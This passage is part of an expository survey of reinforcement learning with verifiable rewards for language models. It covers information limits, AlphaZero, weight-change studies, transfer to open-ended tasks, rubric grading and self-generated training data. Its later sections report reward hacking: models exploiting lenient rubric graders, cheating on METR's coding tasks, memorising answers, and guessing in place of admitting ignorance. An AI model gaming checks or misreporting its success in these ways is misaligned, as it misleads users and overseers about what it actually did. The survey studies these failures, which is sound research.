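A model that guesses at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens starts in the top row, where a verdict carries almost no information. Patel adds that each tenfold rise in the success rate takes roughly the same amount of computation, so a model trained only on verdicts would spend most of its training near the top of the table. Pretraining moves a model down to the rows where verdicts are useful. Verdicts are most informative in the 50 per cent row, where the GRPO update is also strongest.

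In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compared how much information current models get from pretraining and from reinforcement learning. A token of text can provide at most about 16 bits, but a partly trained model already predicts much of what it reads, so he estimated about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining. A pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit per attempt. He assumed attempts of more than 10,000 tokens, since DeepSeek-R1 used 12,000 to 23,000 on a typical AIME problem, which gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take a person an hour or two, he guessed a million tokens per attempt. He concluded that reinforcement learning gives a model between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pretraining does.

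Pretraining also supplies far more information in total. The AI company Thinking Machines pointed out in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) that R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes, which is less than many photographs. At Ord's 3 bits per token, the 14.8 trillion tokens of DeepSeek's pretraining text supplied about 44 trillion bits, over eight million times as much.

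Ord notes that these figures are all upper limits on what a model could learn, and that a model may absorb only part of the information it receives. Much of that information is also of little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, whereas a verdict on a task is nearly always relevant to that task. He still thinks a factor of a million must matter in some way. He guesses that it limits breadth, so that reinforcement learning makes a model very good at the tasks it practises but improves it much less at everything else.

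### The case for imitation

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, argued in July 2026 that language models still get most of their abilities from imitation learning. He accepts that RLVR matters, since companies would hardly pay for it otherwise. He illustrates the relative contributions with invented numbers, in which an untrained network would complete some task with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰, imitation learning raises this to 0.1 per cent, and RLVR raises it to 90 per cent. Imitation learning has then doubled the probability about 322 times, and RLVR about 10 times.

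The calculation helps correct the idea that RLVR builds a mind out of nothing, but it is less informative about any particular ability. Most of the 322 doublings go towards writing intelligible sentences instead of random tokens, which every task requires. The remaining ten turn a system that fails 999 times in a thousand into one that usually succeeds. Counting doublings shows where the improbable parts of a solution came from, but an employer deciding whether to use the model needs to know how often it succeeds.

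Byrnes also points to the chain of thought, which people can still mostly read. A verifier that checks only the answer does nothing to keep the reasoning in ordinary language, so he would expect heavy reinforcement learning to push it towards unreadable text. He takes its readability as a sign that imitation still dominates. This is decent evidence that RLVR has not replaced the model's language, but weaker evidence about how the model chooses its next step, because a mathematician can write in plain English while relying on judgement that took decades to acquire. Developers also work to keep the text readable, as DeepSeek did when it fine-tuned R1 on readable examples.

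He also cites the money that laboratories still spend on examples for models to imitate. According to a June 2026 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, the industry selling expert examples and practice environments earns billions of dollars a year. That total covers material for both imitation and practice, so it shows that imitation is still used but not which kind of training matters more.

### Why a few bits can be enough

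RLVR works much better than the small amount of information in its rewards would suggest. In *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, notes that reinforcement learning often produces strong gains in as few as ten training steps, which pretraining almost never does. He argues that pretraining teaches a model to predict every token, though most tokens make no difference to whether a task succeeds, while the little information in a pass-or-fail reward is all about success.

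Suppose a model often begins its solutions with "Okay" and often drops a minus sign. "Okay" appears about equally often in right and wrong attempts, so over many attempts the updates that make it more likely and less likely cancel out. The dropped minus sign appears mostly in wrong attempts, so training steadily makes it rarer. A model trained to imitate a written solution learns the opening word along with the algebra, because nothing marks one as more important than the other.

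Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, give the same explanation and test it by restricting how much a model can change. They froze all 7 billion weights of a Qwen2.5 model and trained only 13 added numbers, 26 bytes in total. These numbers adjust the network through fixed matrices, most of them computed from its own weights. Reinforcement learning with GRPO raised accuracy on the GSM8K word problems from 76 per cent to 91, while imitation of written solutions raised it to 83. With 120 added numbers, reinforcement learning reached 95 per cent and imitation only 84.

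Part of that gain may come from getting used to the prompt or the answer format, because in another set-up in the same paper the model already scores 88 per cent on GSM8K before this training. The results on harder benchmarks are more convincing. Training 13 numbers raised the average score over GSM8K and five harder benchmarks from 40.3 to 50.1 per cent, and training all 7.6 billion weights raised it to 55.2. The 13 numbers take up only 26 bytes, which cannot contain much mathematics. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and changed mainly in style, for instance by writing longer solutions.

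Millidge supports his account by saying that repeatedly fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts works less well than reinforcement learning, even though fine-tuning gets a signal at every token. *RL in Name Only* (2025) contests this comparison, reporting that a version of such fine-tuning matched GRPO on GSM8K and a number puzzle. But that version also trained on unsuccessful attempts, so it used the verdicts much as GRPO does. Both claims can be true if the improvement depends on the contrast between right and wrong attempts, whether or not the procedure is called reinforcement learning.

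A few bits can also help with many problems if they specify something general. A 500-line program can implement a complete reinforcement learning algorithm. At 40 characters a line and eight bits a character, it takes up 160,000 bits, so R1-Zero's 5.3 million bits could specify about 33 such programs. A habit such as checking each result before using it takes far fewer bits than one of these programs, and would help with thousands of problems, while a list of every town in France would take more bits than the habit and help with very few.

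This shows only that the reward can teach a general procedure, not that training will produce one. Patel doubts that it usually does. Matching a problem to a familiar type earns the same reward as thinking it through when both give the right answer. Matching is also far more common among the attempts, so training crowds out the general method as it does other rare methods.

The way laboratories divide their computing power is also evidence of how much RLVR teaches. A sensible company will move computing power between pretraining and RLVR until an extra hour is worth about the same in either. If it gives RLVR a fifth of the total, a plausible but unconfirmed guess for current models, it must think an extra hour of RLVR is still worthwhile at that level. Pretraining has strongly diminishing returns. On one common estimate, ten times the computation reduces the part of the prediction error that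 training can remove by only about 11 per cent. But the value of an extra hour is weak evidence of which stage contributed most overall. A farmer with plenty of water may spend her next pound on fertiliser, though the crop would die much sooner without water. RLVR could likewise be worth more computing power even if pretraining contributed far more, so Byrnes and the laboratories could both be right.

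Millidge himself accepts much of the argument from information. He thinks reinforcement learning can move a model only a short way, in a very precise direction, and could never teach it a language from scratch. The example of a twenty-step solution illustrated a similar limit. Developers therefore add a stage he calls mid-training, in which the model imitates material resembling the tasks it will later practise. This makes some early attempts succeed and leaves RLVR with less to change.

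The one-bit limit also comes more from the pass-or-fail verdict than from learning from attempts in general. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) calculates that a score from 1 to 10 carries up to 3.3 bits, while written feedback of 1,024 tokens could carry about 17,600. The second figure assumes that every token is equally likely. At Ord's 3 bits per token, it would drop to about 3,000, still far more than one bit. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proposes learning from error messages and records of what a program did when it ran. Even ordinary RLVR can exceed one bit when the model uses tools, because the update then depends on text the model did not write, such as a search result, as well as on the verdict.

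### AlphaZero and its conditions

Board games give the clearest proof that a win-or-lose signal can teach a whole body of skill. In 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, presented AlphaZero, a program that started with the rules of chess, shogi or Go and no human games. It played against itself, beginning with random moves, and became stronger than the best existing programs in each game. For chess it played about 44 million games. Each game could end in a win, a loss or a draw, so each result carried at most 1.6 bits. The total was at most about 70 million bits, only about thirteen times as many as R1-Zero received.

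AlphaZero did not learn from the results alone, though. Its network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, a search program uses the network to explore hundreds of possible continuations, and the search usually finds a better choice than the network's first idea. Training then adjusts the network to minimise, at every position,

(z − v)² − Σ π_a log p_a

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here z is the eventual result of the game and v is the network's prediction of it, while π_a is the share of the search that went to move a and p_a is the probability the network gave that move. The second term is the same kind of loss as in pretraining, except that the program imitates an improved version of itself instead of people. As a reader pointed out in a comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast site about AlphaZero's predecessor AlphaGo, this provides hundreds of bits per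 game.

Yet hardly any of those bits came from outside the system. The rules of chess fit on a few pages, and the search worked out the rest by following their consequences. This seriously weakens any argument that infers a limit on skill directly from the amount of information in a reward. With enough computation, a system can turn a little information into a lot of skill, much as a mathematician can derive a large theory from a few axioms.

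The program learned under unusually good conditions. It could simulate any position exactly with almost no computation, and every game had a definite result. A player facing a copy of itself wins about as often as it loses, so the signal stays near its most informative level as the player improves. A typical chess position has only a few dozen legal moves, and even random play produces some wins. A language model working on a research problem lacks these advantages, except in part when it writes code that it can test or proofs that a program can check. Standard RLVR also has no search that shows the model a better choice at each step.

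AlphaZero's skill was also confined to the game it had practised. Ord recalls that DeepMind had a program that was superhuman at Go but couldn't play noughts and crosses against a child. Byrnes uses AlphaZero to show what reinforcement learning can do when it builds the knowledge itself. He thinks RLVR currently does nothing comparable, because it only makes a small adjustment to a model trained on human writing. This fairly describes the published training runs, but the comparison with AlphaZero doesn't show that the adjustment must stay small.

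### What changes inside the model

If RLVR teaches a model only a few million bits, as the argument from information holds, a small set of trainable numbers should be able to store them all. Thinking Machines tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each of the model's large tables of weights W unchanged and trains a correction made from two much smaller tables, B and A. The corrected table is W′ = W + γBA, where γ is a scaling constant. The smallest version adds about 3 million trainable weights to a model with 8 billion. On mathematics problems, reinforcement learning with this small correction did as well as training the whole network. In imitation learning, small corrections did worse than full training once the dataset was too large for them.

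The result fits the prediction well, though it comes from short training runs on mathematics. Thinking Machines expected that a small correction could also reproduce R1-Zero's training, but it tested much smaller models.

Reinforcement learning leaves most of a model's weights unchanged, even when all of them are free to change. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025), Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that 68.5 to 96 per cent of the weights had stayed the same, including 86 per cent in R1-Zero. Fine-tuning on examples left only 6 to 15 per cent unchanged. In two cases, the team repeated the reinforcement learning, updating only the weights that had changed the first time, and got nearly the same model.

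The 14 per cent of R1-Zero's 671 billion weights that changed is about 94 billion, which is hard to square with Byrnes's suggestion that RLVR may account for only 0.01 per cent of the changes to a model's weights. A weight also counts as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001, and the number format of these models rounds away very small changes, so many weights may have moved slightly without being counted.

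Mukherjee and colleagues found similar sparsity when they fine-tuned a model on its own successful attempts, so reinforcement learning itself may not be the cause. They think the main reason is that the training text is close to what the model would have written anyway. The changes were spread across almost every layer, in a pattern too complex for a small LoRA correction to express. Yet such a correction can work just as well, because many different changes to a network can produce nearly the same behaviour. The pattern of changed weights is therefore a poor guide to how much the model had to learn.

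In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) studied what the changes do by trying to rebuild a trained model's ability from its base model. They recorded the internal activity of trained models as they reasoned and used a small network called a sparse autoencoder to sort the sentences in their reasoning by that activity into 5 to 15 groups. The groups correspond to kinds of reasoning step, such as checking a result or going back to try something else. For each kind, the team then looked for a direction in the base model's activity that would make that model take such a step.

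In the combined system, the base model writes the solution and the trained model runs alongside it. Wherever the two would choose different next tokens, the trained model's activity determines which kind of step to encourage, and the system adds the matching direction to the base model's activity. The measure of success is the share of the gap that this closes:

recovery = (combined − base) / (trained − base)

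If the base model solved 40 per cent of problems and the trained model 80, a combined system that solved 70 per cent would recover 75 per cent of the gap. For four models trained only by reinforcement learning, the system recovered an average of about 76 per cent of the gap, although it intervened at only 5 to 12 per cent of tokens. For four models trained to imitate R1's solutions, it recovered an average of 11 per cent. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RLVR mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already knows, whereas imitating a stronger model can teach it new ones.

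This agrees with the finding by Yue and colleagues that imitating R1 extended a model's range and RLVR did not. It also helps explain how a few bits could matter so much, because knowing when to check one's work is useful and takes little information to learn. But the base model gets more help than the title suggests. Each disagreement also marks a place where the base model was about to do something the trained model would not have done, so some of the benefit may come from avoiding mistakes rather than from timing.

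The evidence covers mathematics problems and models of up to 32 billion weights. It applies less clearly to the strongest current systems, because steering recovered only about 20 per cent of the gap for QwQ-32B, which learned from examples of reasoning before its reinforcement learning. Developers commonly combine the two methods, as DeepSeek did for R1, so the finished model may well have reasoning steps that its base model lacked, even if RLVR did not add them. For models trained only by reinforcement learning, about a quarter of the gap still remained. Some of that may be ability that the method could not capture, or simply the imprecision of steering a network with a dozen directions.

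Some models improve even when the reward doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. In the 2025 "spurious rewards" experiments, researchers ran RLVR with such rewards, including ones assigned at random. Qwen2.5 mathematics models still improved a great deal, while Llama and OLMo models mostly did not. A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so the Qwen models must already have had the ability.

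Random rewards have a consistent effect, which is odd because they make the expected advantage of every attempt zero. The experimenters attributed the effect to the cap on each update, which affects some tokens more than others and ends up favouring what the model already tends to write. Qwen's mathematics models often reason by writing program code, even when they cannot run it, and this works well for them. Training with random rewards made them do it more often. A model without such a helpful habit cannot improve comparably in this way.

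Qwen's earlier training may also have included similar problems. Morris and colleagues raise this possibility to explain why Qwen needed only about a tenth as many trainable numbers as Llama to reach the same performance. Thinking Machines used a Llama model for its main tests because Qwen's pretraining included material that improves mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning adds.

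Correct rewards still did better than random ones on Qwen, and models from other families generally needed correct rewards to improve. But these results show that a higher score after RLVR does not prove that the model learned anything from being right or wrong. Many of the experiments on whether RLVR adds abilities, including most of the mathematics tests by Yue and colleagues, used Qwen2.5 models. Repeating those experiments with random rewards would show how much of each gain depended on the verifier.

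## Whether gains carry over to tasks that no program can check

A program can't check most of the writing, advice and planning that people want from a language model. For example, it can't check whether a letter to a bereaved customer is tactful by comparing it with an answer key. RLVR can improve such work only indirectly, if practice on checkable tasks builds habits that help elsewhere, and that practice can also build habits that make the work worse.

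Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of guessing the answer to a question correctly. Guessing earns an average reward of 0.05, while replying "I don't know" earns nothing. When a GRPO group includes a correct guess, that guess gets a large positive advantage, while wrong guesses and "I don't know" get the same negative one, so training gradually replaces "I don't know" with guesses.

Tu and colleagues report a test of factual questions in which DeepSeek's ordinary chat model left 480 questions without a usable answer and R1 left only 81. R1's higher answer rate was partly justified, because on the questions both models answered, it was right 34.6 per cent of the time, against 27.5 per cent for the chat model, and its stated confidence matched its accuracy better. In the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 family, the number of unanswered questions fell from 2,492 to 63 with reinforcement learning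 for reasoning, but accuracy on the questions both versions answered stayed at about 17 per cent. A version trained only to imitate R1's solutions left 76 unanswered, so imitation can pass on the tendency to answer without any further reward for guessing.

### From mathematics to conversation

Comparisons between RLVR and training on human preferences usually change both the tasks and the reward. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied them separately. They trained the same 4-billion-parameter base model with the same algorithm on 5,000 prompts in each run. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions from many subjects with reference answers, or open-ended requests, such as a teacher asking for help with a science project. The reward came from either a verifier or a reward model without access to correct answers.

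| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) | AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) | Arena-Hard (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects, verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Many subjects, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
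| Open-ended requests, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The conversation scores reflect how often a judge model prefers the trained model's response to one from an older version of GPT-4. Mathematics and programming improved by similar amounts whichever prompts and reward were used. Conversation improved most with a reward model and open-ended requests. More verifiable data did not make up the difference. Another team's model, trained with a verifier on 46 times as many prompts, scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2.

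The model that rose from 4.3 to 29.9 after practising only mathematics was a base model, which had not yet learned to answer requests. On Arena-Hard, a quarter of its responses before training ran on until they hit the length limit, compared with 3 per cent afterwards. Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment on a Llama model that already followed instructions. Training on mathematics with a verifier raised its AlpacaEval 2 score only from 20.8 to 23.3, while training on open-ended requests with the reward model raised it to 35.1. On HumanEval both runs gained less than 2 points, though mathematics with a verifier added about 5 points on MBPP, another programming test. Much of the apparent transfer was probably the base model learning to give complete, well-formed answers, which any of these rewards would teach. But Llama also improved less in mathematics, so its small gains may have other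 causes too.

It is also unclear how much training on open-ended prompts improves mathematical reasoning. Only 4.4 per cent of these prompts concerned mathematics or statistics, yet training on them almost matched RLVR on MATH500. Yin and colleagues attribute this to better reasoning, because reasoning errors fell from 26.6 per cent of the problems to about 20. But they counted broken outputs, such as endless repetition, as reasoning errors, so some of the drop may reflect fewer broken outputs rather than better reasoning.

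Conversational ability is hard to measure because no program can check the responses, whether in training or in testing. Here a grader that had learned human preferences supplied the reward, and a language model judged the result. A second judge, from Google's Gemini family, gave much lower scores but ranked the models in the same order, with 21.9 for the one trained on open-ended requests and 8.9 for the one trained on mathematics. The advantage therefore doesn't depend on one judge's biases, though it could still depend on biases that all such judges share.

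Training on mathematics can also undo some of a model's gains in conversation. When Yin and colleagues trained a model on open-ended requests and then on mathematics with a verifier, its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 61.2 to 52.2. The score fell by less than a point when the second stage used questions from many subjects, so the loss may come more from the narrow range of problems than from the use of a verifier.

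### Right answers by methods that do not carry over

Whether a gain carries over depends on how the model got its answers right, and checking the answers reveals little about that. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) built puzzles that make the method visible. The model sees a short program that turns one string of digits into another, and must find several inputs that produce a given output. Suppose the program replaces each digit with its distance from the next one, counting the first digit as coming after the last, and the output is 22. A two-digit input then needs digits that differ by 2, so 20, 31 and 42 all work. A solver can derive this from the program or guess whole strings and test each one. Guessing soon becomes impractical as the strings get longer, because every extra digit multiplies the number of candidates by ten.

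Pang and Wang trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model with RLVR on 18 programs. On six similar new programs, it scored about 90 per cent and derived its answers 85 per cent of the time. They then tested it on programs whose output differs in length from the input. The score fell to 6 per cent, and the model used derivation in only about half of its attempts. In most failures, it guessed in a loop until it ran out of space. The model often failed to use a good method it already had, even though a verifier could check these tasks perfectly.

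The remedy was to use puzzles with only one solution for half of the training set. These were no more similar to the test and not clearly harder, but guessing almost never finds the only right answer, so the reward favoured derivation more strongly. Averaged over three pairs of runs, the share of answers the model derived on the changed-length programs rose from 48 to 93 per cent, and its score rose from 5 to 22 per cent. The model still lost more than three-quarters of the marks, so choosing the right method was evidently not enough. When single-solution puzzles made up three-quarters of the training set, the model derived its answers even more often but made more mistakes in the derivations.

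A simple classifier could predict the first model's method better than chance from the model's internal activity alone, before it had written any reasoning. This suggests that the model had picked its method by habit. For the model trained on the mixture, the classifier could do this only after the model had worked through the program.

The collapse appeared in a model that Pang and Wang chose because the puzzles were at the edge of its ability. They set aside a Llama model that never learned the task well and a newer Qwen model that reached 98 per cent on the familiar puzzles after 20 steps. Nobody knows whether the newer model would also have stopped using its method. The benefit outside the puzzles was also modest. The untrained model averaged 35.1 per cent across six mathematics benchmarks, the first trained model 35.9 and the one trained on the mixture 39.8. Some of these benchmarks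 have only 30 problems.

A model can also earn full reward without reasoning its way to the answers. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained several small models on eight problems. A Qwen model specialised in mathematics took 302 steps to get within 1 per cent of its highest reward and gained 29.7 points on MATH500. A Llama model took 55 steps and gained 10.8 points. On a set of hard science questions, Qwen gained 10.5 points and Llama gained 3.9. The researchers used another model to judge whether the reasoning in correct solutions justified the answer. In mathematics, Llama's reasoning was judged to do so much less often than Qwen's. Rahman and colleagues conclude that Llama had largely memorised the answers.

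They also replaced some of the correct answers in the key with the wrong answer each model gave most often. Llama's training reward rose at nearly the same pace regardless of how much of the key was wrong. The Qwen models still improved in mathematics and science with 70 per cent of the key corrupted, while Llama's results declined once half of it was wrong.

Memorisation weakens the condition behind the theorem by Wen and colleagues, that sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. In the earlier example these chances were 90 and 10 per cent, and sound attempts received an average advantage of +1.46. If the model has memorised most of the answers, the chances might be 95 and 90 per cent. With the same 20 per cent of attempts using sound reasoning, the average reward is 0.91, the standard deviation is 0.29, and the advantage of a sound attempt is

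(0.8 × 0.05) / 0.29, or about +0.14.

Good reasoning is now barely more likely to earn a reward than bad reasoning. For an essay or a piece of advice, this may be true from the start, because a grader can like a conclusion that the writer reached carelessly.

The model families' results may differ partly because the Qwen models were base models, while the Llama model already followed instructions, so Qwen could gain more simply by learning to answer properly. A further experiment reduces this concern somewhat. Rahman and colleagues took a Llama base model, trained it on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, and fine-tuned it on written solutions that included the full reasoning. RLVR then worked with eight problems and with a mostly wrong answer key. Fine-tuning on the same problems without the reasoning brought little improvement. Whether these models learned anything general from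 reinforcement learning therefore depended largely on their earlier training.

### Reference answers and rubrics

Developers have tried to extend the reward beyond what a simple program can check. The smallest step is to have a model compare the final answer with a reference, so that "three-quarters of a metre" matches "75 cm". Yin and colleagues used such a grader for their questions from many subjects, including some economics and history. This kind of grader covers more subjects, but each question still needs a short correct answer. The grader scores only that answer, which may be why conversation improved so little in that run.

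A rubric goes further by breaking quality into a list of criteria for each prompt. A grader model decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is

R = Σ w_k s_k / Σ w_k

where w_k is the weight of criterion k, and s_k is 1 if the grader accepts it and 0 if not. A medical rubric might give weight 5 to telling the patient to seek urgent care, 3 to naming the likely cause, and 2 to clear language. A response that meets all but the second would earn 7/10. GRPO can use this number exactly as it uses a verifier's verdict. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), describes work that combines verifiers for closed questions with rubrics for open ones and finds the mixture better than either alone.

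The grader's decisions are the weak point. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-weight model on medical rubrics with a cheap grader. Every 20 steps, this grader and a stronger one, which costs about 20 times as much, scored the model's answers to a separate set of medical questions. Both scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger grader's score peaked at 31 per cent and began to fall, while the cheap grader's score kept rising to 72. In science, the stronger grader's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. An overly generous grader would explain higher marks throughout, but not why the two scores moved in opposite directions. The model did improve before the peak, so a developer who knew when to stop could keep most of the gain.

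Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, took the criteria that the grader newly credited the model with meeting and measured the share that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. With a weak grader in medicine, this share grew from 39 per cent early in training to 65 per cent. With a strong grader it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. The weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes, but both graders made the same kinds in nearly the same proportions. In about a third of the cases, the criterion had several parts and the grader accepted a response that met only some of them. In another third, the grader credited something the response had only implied or had left out. In the rest, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic.

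Even with the strong grader, the rubrics left out some aspects of quality. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's responses, but judges who assessed overall quality without it preferred the responses from before training. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The criteria in these rubrics could only add to the reward. A response that meets six of ten equally weighted criteria scores 0.6, and adding a paragraph that touches on three more topics raises the score to 0.9, even if the paragraph contains a mistake, unless a criterion happens to cover that mistake. Mahmoud and colleagues found that such gains correlated with longer, denser answers, but they do not claim to have proved the cause.

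Researchers have tried several ways to make rubrics harder to exploit. Yang and colleagues ignore a random 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick works every time. In science, this raised the average score the stronger grader gave late in training from 50 to 57 per cent, but the score still fell 16 points from its peak. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives priority to criteria that a program can check and shows the grader only the material it needs. *Open Rubric System* (2026) has the grader compare pairs of responses instead of scoring each one alone. These measures make exploitation harder, but they still need a person or model that can recognise good work.

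### Passing the check without doing the task

Reward hacking also occurs where the check is a program, because a test covers only part of what its author wanted. METR, a research organisation, estimates the length of task that an AI system can complete half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, it estimated 11.3 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol if attempts that involved cheating counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider the figures robust, and its tasks cannot support reliable estimates above 16 hours. Still, the gap shows that the measured ability of a leading model can depend heavily on whether cheating counts as success. It does not show how often Sol cheated, because a few extra successes can move the estimate a long way when a model passes nearly all the tasks in a test.

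Cheating is better evidence of what a model's training encouraged than of low intelligence, since finding a way around a check may take considerable skill. If training rewards passing more than honest failure, a capable model has more ways to earn the reward than a weak one does, including some its developer did not intend.

Reports about OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra describe a related gap between skill at hard problems and a grasp of what the user wants. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI on Substack, collected users' impressions in November 2026 and concluded that the model combines very high intelligence with "very low wisdom". In his view, it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what it has been asked to do, and it pursues whatever an AI grader would mark highly. One user said it had finished a mathematics project after two months of work with a rival model. Every, a 30-person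 company that tries new models on its own work, reported that nobody there had switched back to it, that its writing had got worse, and that it stopped too early on large programming jobs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the company had more to do to make its new models "nice to work with".

These reports come from users who answered a blogger's request for opinions, so they are not a representative sample. Several users praised the model's judgement or its explanations. The only relevant measurement in the collection also favours Astra, which scored 37.6 per cent on an alignment test by the research firm SemiAnalysis, while the next best model scored 9.3. Astra did better largely because it asked for permission before acting and did not leak personal data in healthcare and insurance tasks. Mowshowitz doubts that such tests measure the right thing. A model could ask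 permission when it should and still misread a vague request, so the score and the complaints may both be accurate. Neither shows that RLVR is responsible, because a model's manner depends on every stage of its training.

### A lack of rewards or a lack of judgement

These failures have two possible explanations. Models may show poor judgement in open-ended work because nobody has yet managed to reward good judgement there. Or this kind of training may only teach models skills piecemeal, so that they would continue to lack the general good sense that lets a person handle a task nobody has prepared them for.

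The results of Yin and colleagues support the first explanation. Conversation improved quickly once they rewarded it, and was still improving when they stopped training. The AlpacaEval 2 scores were 35, 46 and 61 with 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 open-ended prompts, although the larger sets also meant more training steps. The benefit of the strong grader in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues also fits this explanation. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak grader peaked and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with the strong grader kept improving until the end of training.

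Critics can point to the digit puzzles, where the reward was perfect but the model still dropped a good method as soon as the task looked unfamiliar. A better grader could not have helped, because the model was already getting nearly full marks in training. But a different set of puzzles fixed the problem, and in the experiments on memorisation, the fix was written reasoning before the reinforcement learning. Neither fix needed a new kind of network or learning algorithm, so it is hard to argue that the method can only produce brittle skills. Critics can still object that people had to notice each failure and design the fix, whereas a person with good sense would sometimes notice for herself that she was getting nowhere.

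Human skills also have limited transfer, and a brilliant chess player may be a poor judge of investments, so it is more useful to compare how much skills transfer in people and in models. A developer could reward a model for many kinds of open-ended work, such as medical advice, editing and negotiation, but not for teaching, and then have experienced teachers judge its lessons without knowing which version of the model wrote them. If teaching improved almost as much as the rewarded kinds of work, the missing rewards would matter much less than they seem to now. If it hardly improved, developers might still train a model for each kind of work separately, but they would have to anticipate what people will ask of it. The small-model results suggest that transfer is limited, at least from mathematics, though those runs were short and mostly used a single exchange without extended reasoning. They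 also don't show how much would transfer in a much larger model that practised a far wider range of tasks.

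## Learning from self-made problems, and the new results in mathematics

Nearly all the training described so far depends on people to write the problems, answer keys and rubrics. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, note that this gets harder as models approach the level of experts, because fewer people know the right answers. Developers would therefore like models to produce their own training material, which is one form of synthetic data. One objection is that a model cannot learn from itself anything it doesn't already know. How far this holds depends on what happens to the model's output before the model trains on it.

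### Retraining on unfiltered output

The objection is right if a model trains on generated text as is. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained models on text that earlier models had written, and found that the models degraded over the generations. Researchers now call this model collapse.

When each model learns only from text written by the previous one, sampling alone can make rare subjects disappear. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 mentions a certain rare disease, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 sentences. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent. If that happens, no later model can learn about the disease. The chance that the disease has vanished by the fifth generation is about 73 per cent, even if every model copies the frequencies in its training text exactly. Common subjects survive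 much longer, so the text gradually loses its variety.

Collapse depends on throwing the human text away. The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry’s fix for running out of data …* contrasts Shumailov's result with later work by Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and co-authors, who found no collapse when they added the synthetic text to the human text instead of replacing it. For linear regression, a simple statistical model, they worked out why. If each generation trains only on the output of the one before, the error from sampling grows in proportion to the number of generations, so that after ten it is ten times as large. If each new batch joins the old ones, the i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the data and adds only 1/i² as much error. The total is then at most

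1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6

or about 1.64 times the error of the first generation, however long the process continues.

Developers already use synthetic text on a large scale. Microsoft's Phi-4 trained on roughly 400 billion synthetic tokens, and Nvidia has released a synthetic collection of about 10 trillion. Mixing in human text stops the loss of information that comes from training on model-generated text, but it doesn't explain how a model could gain anything from such text. A synthetic textbook may present known material more clearly than its sources, but a model that has never read about a disease cannot write an accurate chapter on it.

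### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

A model could instead grade its own answers. In majority voting, it attempts a problem many times, and training treats the most common answer as the right one. This is RLVR without ground truth, or known correct answers. When He and colleagues trained a Qwen3 base model with 1.7 billion weights this way, on the roughly 17,000 mathematics problems from DAPO, it did as well for a while as a model trained with the correct answers, and sometimes better. Then its answers to each problem became more consistent while its accuracy fell.

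The mathematics of the update explains both phases. Let p be the share of attempts that give the majority answer, and let β be the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. The best the model can do in one round is to move to

p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

which means that the odds of the majority answer, p/(1 − p), are multiplied by e^(1/β). Suppose a model answers 17 in 40 per cent of its attempts and 19, the right answer, in 35 per cent, with the rest scattered. If each round doubles the odds of the majority answer, the share of 17 goes from 40 per cent to 57, 73, 84 and 91. The other answers keep their proportions to one another, so the share of 19 falls from 35 per cent to 5 in four rounds. A real update moves only part of the way, but in the same direction.

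The formula does not use the correct answer. If the majority answer had been right, the same four rounds would have made the model highly reliable on that problem. So the early gains come from problems where the correct answer was already the model's most common one, and the later losses come from the rest. He and colleagues also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, with a related reward for confidence. On 22 of them, the model only became more confident in its first answer, whether right or wrong. It switched to the right answer on two problems and to a wrong answer on one.

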